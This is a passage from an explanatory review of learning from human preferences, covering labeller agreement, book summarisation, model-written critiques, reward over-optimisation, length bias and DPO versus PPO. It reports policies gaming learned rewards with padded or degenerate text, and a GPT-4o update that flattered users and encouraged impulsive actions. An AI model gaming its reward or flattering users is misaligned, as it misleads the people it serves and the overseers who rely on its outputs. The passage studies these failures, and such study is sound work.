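Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If every pair had been equally hard and labellers had made mistakes independently, agreement would have risen to 81%, so labellers probably tended to make mistakes on the same pairs. The researchers still usually collected only one label per pair, because they could get labels on three different pairs for the same effort.

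A reward model can also be more reliable than the individuals who trained it. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63% of about 320 comparisons, a rate they called poor. Yet their largest reward model, trained on those crowdworkers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. It had learned what many people's choices had in common, so one person's mistakes had little effect.

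The 2019 experiments show the difference between random and shared errors. Labellers who chose the happiest continuation agreed with each other at only 0.17, but 5,000 of their choices were enough to train a model that wrote clearly more positive text. On Reddit summaries, labellers agreed more, at 0.28, and the model learned to copy. They also matched each other more often than they matched the researchers, which would happen if many of them took the same shortcut of choosing copied text. On positive text, labellers matched the researchers more often than each other. The rates that involve researchers have margins of error of five percentage points, so this pattern could be due to chance. Still, labellers can agree for the wrong reasons, so their agreement alone doesn't show that the labels are good.

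Collecting more labels does not remove an error that most labellers share. Anthropic's researchers did not expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. In the 2020 summarisation project, the reward model gave length even more weight than the labellers did. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

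### Whose preferences the models learned

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they would judge good, and hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They told labellers to give the most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity, accuracy, purpose, brevity and style. Someone summarising medical records would probably put accuracy first, which could reverse the label on the same pair of summaries.

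Twenty-one of the labellers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About 45% were American and 30% Filipino, 62% were women, and 85% had a university degree. Two thirds were under 40 and nobody was 60 or older. The respondents may not be typical of all the labellers, and some labellers did much more of the work than others.

Anthropic relied on an even narrower group at first. About 20 US-based crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers had also tried an international pool, and spot checks suggested that its work was considerably worse, but they did not study this systematically. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking, but most of the data came from those 20 or so workers.

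Stiennon and colleagues thought that using researchers' judgement as the standard was reasonable for summaries but probably wrong for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. They argued that people from the groups a model affects should help define good behaviour, and that developers should hire them as labellers.

Hiring labellers from smaller groups may not be enough if developers then average everyone's labels. Suppose 10% of labellers belong to a group that chooses reply A 10% of the time, and the rest choose it 70% of the time. Overall, A wins 64% of the labels, so the reward model scores it higher for everyone. Developers could give the smaller group's labels more weight or train a separate reward model for it. Either way, they have to decide how much each group's preferences should count, and collecting more comparisons won't settle that.

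### Judging summaries of whole books

To judge a summary of a novel properly, a person has to read the novel, which takes many hours, compared with a minute or two for a Reddit post. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this long reading by splitting the work into steps small enough for people to check.

A program first cuts the book into passages. The model summarises each passage, using its summaries of earlier passages as context. The program then joins groups of summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarises each group. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book. Each step aims to make the text five to ten times shorter. At ten times, a 100,000-word novel becomes 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100.

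Labellers wrote example summaries for these steps and compared pairs of summaries by the model. They judged each summary only against the text that went into that step, which could be a passage or a set of earlier summaries. The researchers estimated that having people read whole books would have made each label more than 50 times as expensive. The rest of the training followed the 2020 method.

For the final test, the researchers paid two labellers to read each of 40 popular books in full. The books were published in 2020, and the model had not seen them in training. The labellers wrote their own summaries, then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed on the relative quality of the model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. If each judgement compared two summaries, that is about 0.6 after correcting for chance.

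The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 on over 5% of its summaries and 5 on over 15%. On average, its summaries were still much worse than those written by people, and many read like a list of events.

Whole-book summaries were rated well below the summaries from any single step, because errors accumulate. If each of three steps kept 90% of the important information, the final summary would keep only 73%. Mistakes can also pass from one step to the next without any labeller noticing. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, which the rest of the chapter shows is an invitation to dance. The model, working from the passage, wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller judging the next step would see only this summary, so a new summary that repeated the mistake would count as accurate.

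Some of what matters in a book also can't be seen in any single passage. A detail in a mystery may seem trivial until the ending. Love or resentment may build up through moments that are each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

Training on more of the steps did not solve these problems. Models trained only on summarising the first group of passages and combining those summaries did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. One possible reason is that the later steps summarise the model's own earlier summaries, which change with each round of training.

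Wu and colleagues also tested the summaries without ratings, by having another model use them to answer questions about books and film scripts. Its answers scored 21.0 on ROUGE-L when based on the set of summaries from just before the last step and 18.5 when based on the final summary, so the last step had evidently removed some useful information.

The project also included a version of the control missing in 2020, because the same labellers wrote example summaries and made comparisons. For a 6-billion-parameter model summarising single passages, 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data, the mixture was significantly better than written summaries alone. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect. Part of the advantage seen in 2020 therefore probably came from learning from comparisons, and not just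 from paying people to think carefully about summaries.

### Using a model to find flaws

Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best one. Two people may disagree about which flaw matters most but still agree that both are real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could help people find such flaws.

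The OpenAI team trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. It learned both tasks by imitating people. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries written by the model and by people. Some of the human-written summaries were honest attempts, while others contained a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. In half the trials, labellers saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, which they could use, edit or ignore.

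| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms of the misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries criticised | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The deliberate flaws provide the best evidence because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong. Without them, the extra criticisms might only have shown that labellers believed whatever the model suggested, especially as they edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they used. The people who wrote the flaws also judged which criticisms were valid, and the share judged valid hardly changed when labellers had help.

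Labellers working alone missed nearly three quarters of the deliberate flaws, even with no time limit. They also rated the model's summaries 0.7 points higher than labellers with help did. Ratings in the earlier summarisation projects may therefore have been somewhat generous too, although those projects used different tasks and instructions.

The criticisms mostly pointed out minor flaws, and some were nit-picking. The task was also fairly easy, taking people at most about ten minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about work that people can hardly judge. Criticisms were not clearly easier to judge than summaries either. Labellers agreed about 75% of the time when comparing criticisms and when comparing summaries, and a false criticism of a good summary can look just like a true criticism of a bad one.

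Saunders and colleagues also found signs that the model could detect flaws that it failed to explain. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries it had written. In the first, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, it criticised each summary, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. The first method picked better summaries, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models. Part of this advantage may come from cues other than flaws, such as a writing style that the model associates with careless labellers. The second method worked better on addition problems and reading-comprehension questions.

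The team did not train the summariser on judgements people made with the model's help, so the experiment doesn't show whether such help leads to better summaries. The experiment also used a critic trained only by imitation. A critic trained by reinforcement learning to win labellers' approval could learn to write convincing but wrong criticisms.

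## What goes wrong when a learned reward is pursued too far?

A reward model that slightly overrates long summaries does little harm if it only ranks existing summaries, but more if a policy is trained to raise its score, because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Typically, quality improves for a while and then declines, even as the score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

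### Higher scores, worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could optimise against one of their earlier reward models, which had 1.3 billion parameters. They trained several summarisers with PPO, each with a different KL penalty, and had labellers compare the results with Reddit users' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. When weaker penalties allowed more optimisation, the reward model's scores kept rising, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

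The published over-optimised summaries come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting model, compared with 14 for the project's final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. One begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Nearly every sample has three question marks in the middle and a plea such as "pls halp" at the end, whatever the post was about, though the summaries still give the rough gist.

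The reward model had never learned to judge such text. It was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, of which only about 2,600 included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. That policy had drifted just 1.8 nats from its starting model.

Even the project's final reward models had weaknesses that a policy could exploit. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about 66% of the time, and the larger one about 25%. But the larger model scored a post's title repeated twice above the title alone about 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model. Such errors matter little while they are rare in the text being scored, but training makes them common.

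### How far best-of-N sampling goes

Best-of-N sampling helps to put these distances in perspective because its KL divergence has an exact formula. Suppose no two outputs have the same score, and let u be the share of the reference model's outputs that score below a particular one. To win, that output must beat N − 1 others, so best-of-N makes it N · u^(N−1) times as probable as the reference model does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning outputs. For these, log u averages −1/N, which gives

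KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 1.84 nats for N = 16 (2.7726 − 0.9375) and 3.17 nats for N = 64. Because it grows with the logarithm of N, reaching 14 nats would take about 3.3 million draws per summary, and reaching 250 nats would take about 10^109.

Stiennon and colleagues found that at the same average reward, labellers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be about equally good, although the PPO policies had drifted further. The extra drift doesn't mean that PPO optimises the reward that much harder, because training can change a policy in ways that add to the KL divergence without affecting the reward. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of one method, but not for comparing different methods.

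### A model in place of the labellers

Repeating this experiment for many reward models would require a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a policy against each one and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's replies.

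With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two formulas:

Best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. A larger a means faster early gains, and a larger b means an earlier decline. By the first formula, the gain from best-of-N falls back to zero at twice the distance where it peaks, or four times the KL divergence. By the second, the gain from reinforcement learning falls back to zero at 2.72 times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

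They used the square root because, for small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. In the report's first example, which has three possible continuations, reward rose almost linearly with d, and the best policies gained between 1.5 and 1.6 points per unit of d at all three penalty strengths. Bai and colleagues found a similar near-linear rise when they trained Anthropic's assistants. Gao and colleagues also found one, after an early bend, in the scores from their smaller reward models. This rise can't be used to detect over-optimisation, because it continues after the gold score has started to fall.

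Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, where a feature such as length no longer indicates quality. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error follow bell curves with equal variance. On average, half of any apparent gain is then real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines.

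They give an example of best-of-N answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", chosen by a very small reward model:

| N | Answer chosen | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Individual questions don't follow the average trend closely. The last row also shows a weakness of the experiment, because the gold model scored a laboured description of a pothole above the correct answer. A high gold score therefore doesn't guarantee that people would like the answer.

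Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold scores that policies reached. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Surprisingly, the KL penalty gave no more benefit than stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the policy got the same gold score whether or not it had trained with the penalty. The researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

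### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented shortcut. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. But when an improvement made the summary longer, it scored the edited version higher 89.2% of the time, about as often as people preferred it (88.6%).

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human comparisons of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and dialogue written by a model told to be more or less helpful (RLCD). They grouped the outputs by length into bands 20 tokens wide and calculated how much the reward had risen within each band. They also trained policies with a reward for approaching a target length instead of a learned reward.

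| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The judges in the last two rows were language models standing in for people, and they may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the wins. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than training on length did (141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to add descriptive detail instead. The longer answers may have been better, but the policy learned to write them without human preferences.

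The preference data only partly explains the length bias. The longer answer won just 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The model had learned little from most comparisons, and when it predicted a strong preference, rightly or wrongly, it usually favoured the longer answer.

No correction worked on all three datasets. Tripling the KL penalty or penalizing length in the reward still left the outputs longer than the starting model's, and some runs failed to learn. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often worked well on Stack. The policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's and beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the balanced data produced a reward model that was right only 52.6% of the time.

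Methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model also suffer from over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

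### Less variety

Preference training makes a model's outputs less varied even when the reward is perfect. In the example with three continuations, two independent draws from the reference model match 46% of the time. Draws from the policy trained with the weakest penalty match 88% of the time, because it nearly always produces the continuation with the highest reward. An imperfect reward can also make the outputs for different inputs resemble each other, as when inputs about a fridge repair and a gymnastics class both produced "pls".

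In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues reported that models trained with RLHF produced less diverse text, including on the TL;DR dataset. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, says low variety is characteristic of such models and that rewarding variety directly doesn't always fix it. It adds that a pretrained model's probabilities often match how likely its answers are to be right, and that RLHF can weaken this match.

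The loss of variety may not bother someone who wants one good summary, but it matters more to someone who wants ten different story ideas. It also leaves best-of-N sampling with fewer distinct outputs to choose from.

### When users like the flaw

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

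ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the votes probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and gave no measurements separating the changes' effects. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

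In the summarisation experiment, labellers noticed the decline as soon as they compared the summaries. With GPT-4o, human feedback was misleading. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

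The sycophancy in OpenAI's model is closer to what happened in 2019, when labellers rewarded copied summaries, than to a reward model failing on unfamiliar text. Gao and colleagues explicitly left such cases out of their study, since their gold model's preferences were correct by definition. With a larger reward model or more votes, OpenAI would only have predicted users' approval more accurately. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

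### Stopping, relabelling and combining models

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. The reward model's own score can't show when to stop, so developers need fresh human judgements or another trusted measure. Stopping early also limits the gains, because it doesn't improve the reward.

Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs improves the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward model on about 12,000 comparisons that included summaries from policies optimised against an earlier reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of such updates. If training covers distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score should rise by an extra b · d · log k. At the distance where a single run would peak, the gold score would be 69% higher with two stages than with one. The estimate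 assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, which the team did not test.

Researchers have also tried ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. Ensembles help when the models make different mistakes, because the others may still score an output accurately when one overrates it. They help less when all the models have learned the same bias, such as a preference for length, from the same labels. *PIRA* (2025) describes their protection as partial. It also notes that keeping a policy close to its training data often leaves some of the model's potential unused, and that more elaborate uncertainty-based methods are often hard to apply.

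A newer idea is to look for signs of over-optimisation in the policy's internal activations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. In a small comparison, the policy's activations differed clearly between eight over-optimised replies and eight normal ones. The paper proposes feeding such activations to the reward model during training so that it can adapt as the policy changes.

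*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need to both limit optimisation and improve the reward. Limits don't make an unreliable reward accurate, and a reshaped reward can still fail if optimisation is too aggressive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking the finished model with new human judgements, prompts designed to cause failures, safety tests and calibration checks. The human judgements need to cover more than approval, because the GPT-4o update had already passed a test of whether users liked it.

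## Is reinforcement learning needed to learn from preferences?

Reinforcement learning was the most computationally demanding and fragile part of the early experiments. PPO needed four large networks, and two runs with the same settings could give very different results. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on people's comparisons, much like supervised fine-tuning. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested it on the three kinds of task used in the early experiments: writing positive text, summarising Reddit posts and replying as an assistant. These have become standard tests of preference training. In 2024, Hugging Face described the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts as one of the most popular benchmarks for RLHF, alongside Anthropic's dialogues.

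### Solving for the reward

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). The formula gives a policy for any reward. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives a reward for any policy instead:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, but the pairwise loss for reward models uses only the difference between two outputs' scores. Both outputs answer the same input, so both scores contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that depends only on probabilities the networks can calculate:

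loss = −log σ( β log( π(preferred|x) / ρ(preferred|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / ρ(rejected|x) ) )

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred reply 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model and the rejected reply a twentieth as probable. The log-ratios are +2 and −3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the predicted preference is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, the policy was the same as the reference model, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

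Each training step raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by one minus the predicted preference. The weight is 0.38 in this example and would be higher if the policy had ranked the pair the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a summariser without this weight, it wrote "girl when when when" and kept repeating "when".

DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and the policy generates no text during training. The drawback is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 for the preferred reply and −10 for the rejected one also give a loss of 0.47, although the preferred reply is about 150 times less probable than under the reference model. The lost probability goes to other replies, possibly ones that nobody has compared.

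### Reviews, summaries and dialogue

In the first test, GPT-2 continued film reviews from their first two to eight tokens. A sentiment classifier replaced the human labeller, as in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 trial run. It ranked four continuations of each of 25,000 openings, which produced 150,000 pairs. Rafailov and colleagues did 22 training runs with various methods and settings, regularly measuring each policy's classifier score and KL divergence from the reference model.

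DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Those scores were the true reward, so PPO's shortfall must have come from the optimisation, as it had in the 2019 rehearsal.

For summaries, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had published. GPT-4 chose between each model's summary and the Reddit user's. When both models always picked the most probable next token, DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%. With more random sampling, PPO's win rate fell to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone brought no significant improvement. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

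Rafailov and colleagues also had people compare three sets of summaries with PPO's best ones, to check GPT-4's judgement. In a simple prompt, they asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points, and in a second prompt they also asked for no unimportant details.

| Compared with PPO's best summaries | DPO | Imitation only | PPO, more random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's win rate | 58% | 43% | 17% |
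| GPT-4's win rate, simple question | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4's win rate, concise question | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 agreed with people, concise question | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| People agreed with each other | 65% | – | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, so it seems a reasonable substitute for an extra labeller. But the wording of the question changed which method won. With the simple question, GPT-4 favoured PPO over DPO because it chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. It still agreed with people on 70% of the individual DPO comparisons, slightly more often than with the concise question. A judge can therefore agree with people on most pairs and still rank two methods wrongly if its mistakes mostly favour one of them. The researchers used the concise question for their main results because its win rates were closer to people's.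 The 58% from human judges is based on 272 responses, so chance could shift it by about six points either way.

The dialogue test provides less evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, another open model, on Anthropic's comparisons and had GPT-4 compare its replies with the replies crowdworkers had preferred. For PPO, they used a model that someone else had trained on the same data, but they found no prompt or sampling setting that made it better than the untuned Pythia. They therefore used best-of-N sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well as or better than choosing the best of 128 replies, without having to generate 128 replies for every answer. Best-of-N sampling stopped improving at about 64 to 128 replies.

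Best-of-N is a useful baseline because it tests the reward model without using PPO. If best-of-N improves the replies and PPO does not, the reward model can't be the only problem. Best-of-N is a less convincing substitute for a well-trained PPO model, which could have done better or worse.

GPT-4 was also an unreliable judge of facts in this test. In one published example, a user asked for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. DPO's reply said African Americans were "the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States" at the time, and it broke off at the length limit. GPT-4 preferred it to the crowdworkers' choice because it gave more detailed information. GPT-4 was asked only which reply was more helpful, so the test also did not measure harmlessness, which was the focus of half of Anthropic's project.

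### Rebuilding the 2020 summariser

PPO's poor results in such tests could be due to how people programmed it. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Hugging Face and its collaborators rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summariser with open models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They listed more than 20 details of the data and code and trained each size with four random seeds.

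Several of the details concern how a summary ends. Programs add filler tokens to make all the texts in a batch the same length, and many use the end-of-text token as the filler. Training then skips every end-of-text token, including the real one, so the model never learns to end its summaries. The reward model's score is meaningful only at the end-of-text token, the only place its training loss applied. Elsewhere its scores were almost always negative, whatever the summary was like. The team gave any summary without an end-of-text token a fixed reward of −1, which also discouraged long summaries.

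The researchers also turned off dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout gives the same token a different probability each time, so PPO can't properly measure how far the policy has moved, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. They also tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch. Whitening made summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often, but it made no difference among summaries of similar length.

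The results improved with size, as OpenAI's had. The reward models predicted 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the human choices in the validation data. GPT-3.5, which was used as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit users' nearly 80% of the time. This isn't comparable with the 70% OpenAI reported in 2020, because OpenAI used human labellers. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the imitation models, and longer summaries won more often. But the PPO models beat the imitation models at every length, so length can't explain the whole gain.

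Two runs with the smallest model over-optimised badly, reaching KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. Their reward was higher than that of the other runs even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Someone who had tried only one of these seeds might have concluded that PPO doesn't work.

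The team also trained DPO on the same comparisons in the same order and used the reward implied by its probabilities to predict people's choices. At all three sizes, its predictions were less accurate than the ordinary reward model's. They suggest this is partly because a reward model can change a score greatly through its last layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. With β at 0.05, the team's setting, predicting a 95% preference requires the two log-ratios to differ by about 59. The implied rewards of both the preferred and the rejected summaries also tended to fall during training, which the loss permits.

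### PPO against DPO again

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, noted that DPO often won academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO. They compared the two methods by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's dialogues, running PPO themselves. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties.

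They also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new replies, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the labeled replies. PPO's lead shrank to 36% against 28%. This suggests that part of DPO's disadvantage came from learning only from replies that other models had written.

A test on the safety data of Dai and colleagues gave a similar result. Xu and colleagues started with a model trained to follow general instructions, whose answers differed from those in the safety comparisons. PPO raised the share of safe replies to 99.5%, but DPO reached only 55.4%. When they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe replies from the dataset, DPO reached 71.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO after that raised the share to 99.9%. Even then, DPO's replies scored far lower than PPO's on helpfulness. The scores came from reward and cost models that were not used in training.

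Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible replies. The reference model produces the first two with a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. In one comparison, a person preferred the first to the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second reply has a probability of zero, even if the policy now produces the third 90% of the time. PPO could not arrive at such a policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for a reply that the reference model never produces.

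Real language models give every reply at least a tiny probability, so the infinite penalty is artificial. But the third reply still doesn't affect the loss. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight replies, DPO raised the probability of one reply from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the comparisons didn't include it. PPO's reward model also overrated some missing replies, but PPO applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy generates, which kept their probabilities low.

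### Fresh outputs or fixed ones

PPO and DPO differ both in their loss and in the text they learn from, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used one loss throughout and changed only the text. Their loss resembles DPO's, but it pushes the gap between the log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of always rewarding a wider gap.

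The offline version learned from a fixed set of comparisons. In the online version, the policy kept generating new pairs, and a preference model trained on those same comparisons labelled the better text in each. Unlike in 2019, people did not label anything during training, so both versions used the same number of human judgements.

The Google DeepMind team tested the online and offline versions on OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. At the same KL divergence, the online version generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Its advantage was largest for summaries and helpfulness. The researchers had tried many settings for the offline version but only one for the online version, which favored the offline version.

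They then tested explanations for the gap:

- The online policy might see more varied text. The team saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. This helped little, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it nearly closed the gap.
- The fixed outputs might be too poor. Training offline on pairs written by a finished online policy, which were much better, brought only a small improvement.
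- The offline policy might be worse at telling good outputs from bad. In fact it picked the better output in 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs, while the online policy managed less than 50%, yet wrote better outputs.
- The policies might be too small. The gap remained when the team used larger ones.

It did help to generate the fixed pairs with a model close to the policy's starting point, as happens at the beginning of an online run. Shuffling the pairs lightly did no harm, but shuffling them heavily did, presumably because the policy was then learning from outputs it would no longer write, or would not write yet. Outputs like the policy's own are therefore more useful for training than good outputs.

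The evidence shares a weakness with Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation, which is that a model took the place of people. An 11-billion-parameter model both provided the labels and judged the final results. The online version's preference model had 770 million parameters and came from the same family. It may therefore have predicted the larger model's judgements better than it would have predicted people's, which would favour the online version.

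Later methods are designed to use fresh outputs without all of PPO's drawbacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a middle ground. The current policy generates several replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair for the DPO loss. The updated policy then generates new replies for the next step.

| Method | Outputs used for training | Networks needed |
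|---|---|---|
| DPO | A fixed set, often by other models | Policy, reference |
| Online DPO | The policy's latest | Policy, reference, reward model |
| PPO | The policy's latest | Policy, reference, reward model, value function |

Labelling at every step is expensive, especially if people do it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a cheaper compromise, mixing existing comparisons with a batch of outputs that the policy generates before training. Stiennon and colleagues similarly collected their data in batches in 2020.

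Researchers still disagreed in 2025 about whether DPO or PPO works better. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) cites the 2023 results as evidence that PPO does worse. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online training may sometimes work better, but argues that fixing DPO's flaws could change the result. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains that PPO learns from noisy estimates of the reward, whereas DPO's loss is less noisy and works on outputs from any source. However, lowering DPO's loss is not guaranteed to raise the expected reward.

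### What short texts leave out

Reviews, summaries and single replies are good for testing whether a method works at all. They are short, so researchers can run each experiment with several random seeds, and a bad summary is easy to recognise. When a classifier serves as the true reward, researchers can also measure exactly how much reward a method gains per unit of KL divergence.

Such tasks are much less useful for choosing between two methods that both work. DPO's lead over PPO on Reddit summaries was four points, and rewording the question given to GPT-4 shifted a similar comparison by seven points. Model judges also tend to score longer outputs higher, and preference training makes outputs longer. A fair comparison therefore needs outputs of similar length and at least some human judgements, ideally from people who check the facts.

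Current models also do much longer tasks, such as writing programs or researching a question over many steps, and DPO can be applied to these too. *OffSeeker* (2026) used it on research agents to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. It had a model make several attempts at each task, then paired the two best with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering. Each preference compares whole attempts, so it gives little information about which step went wrong.

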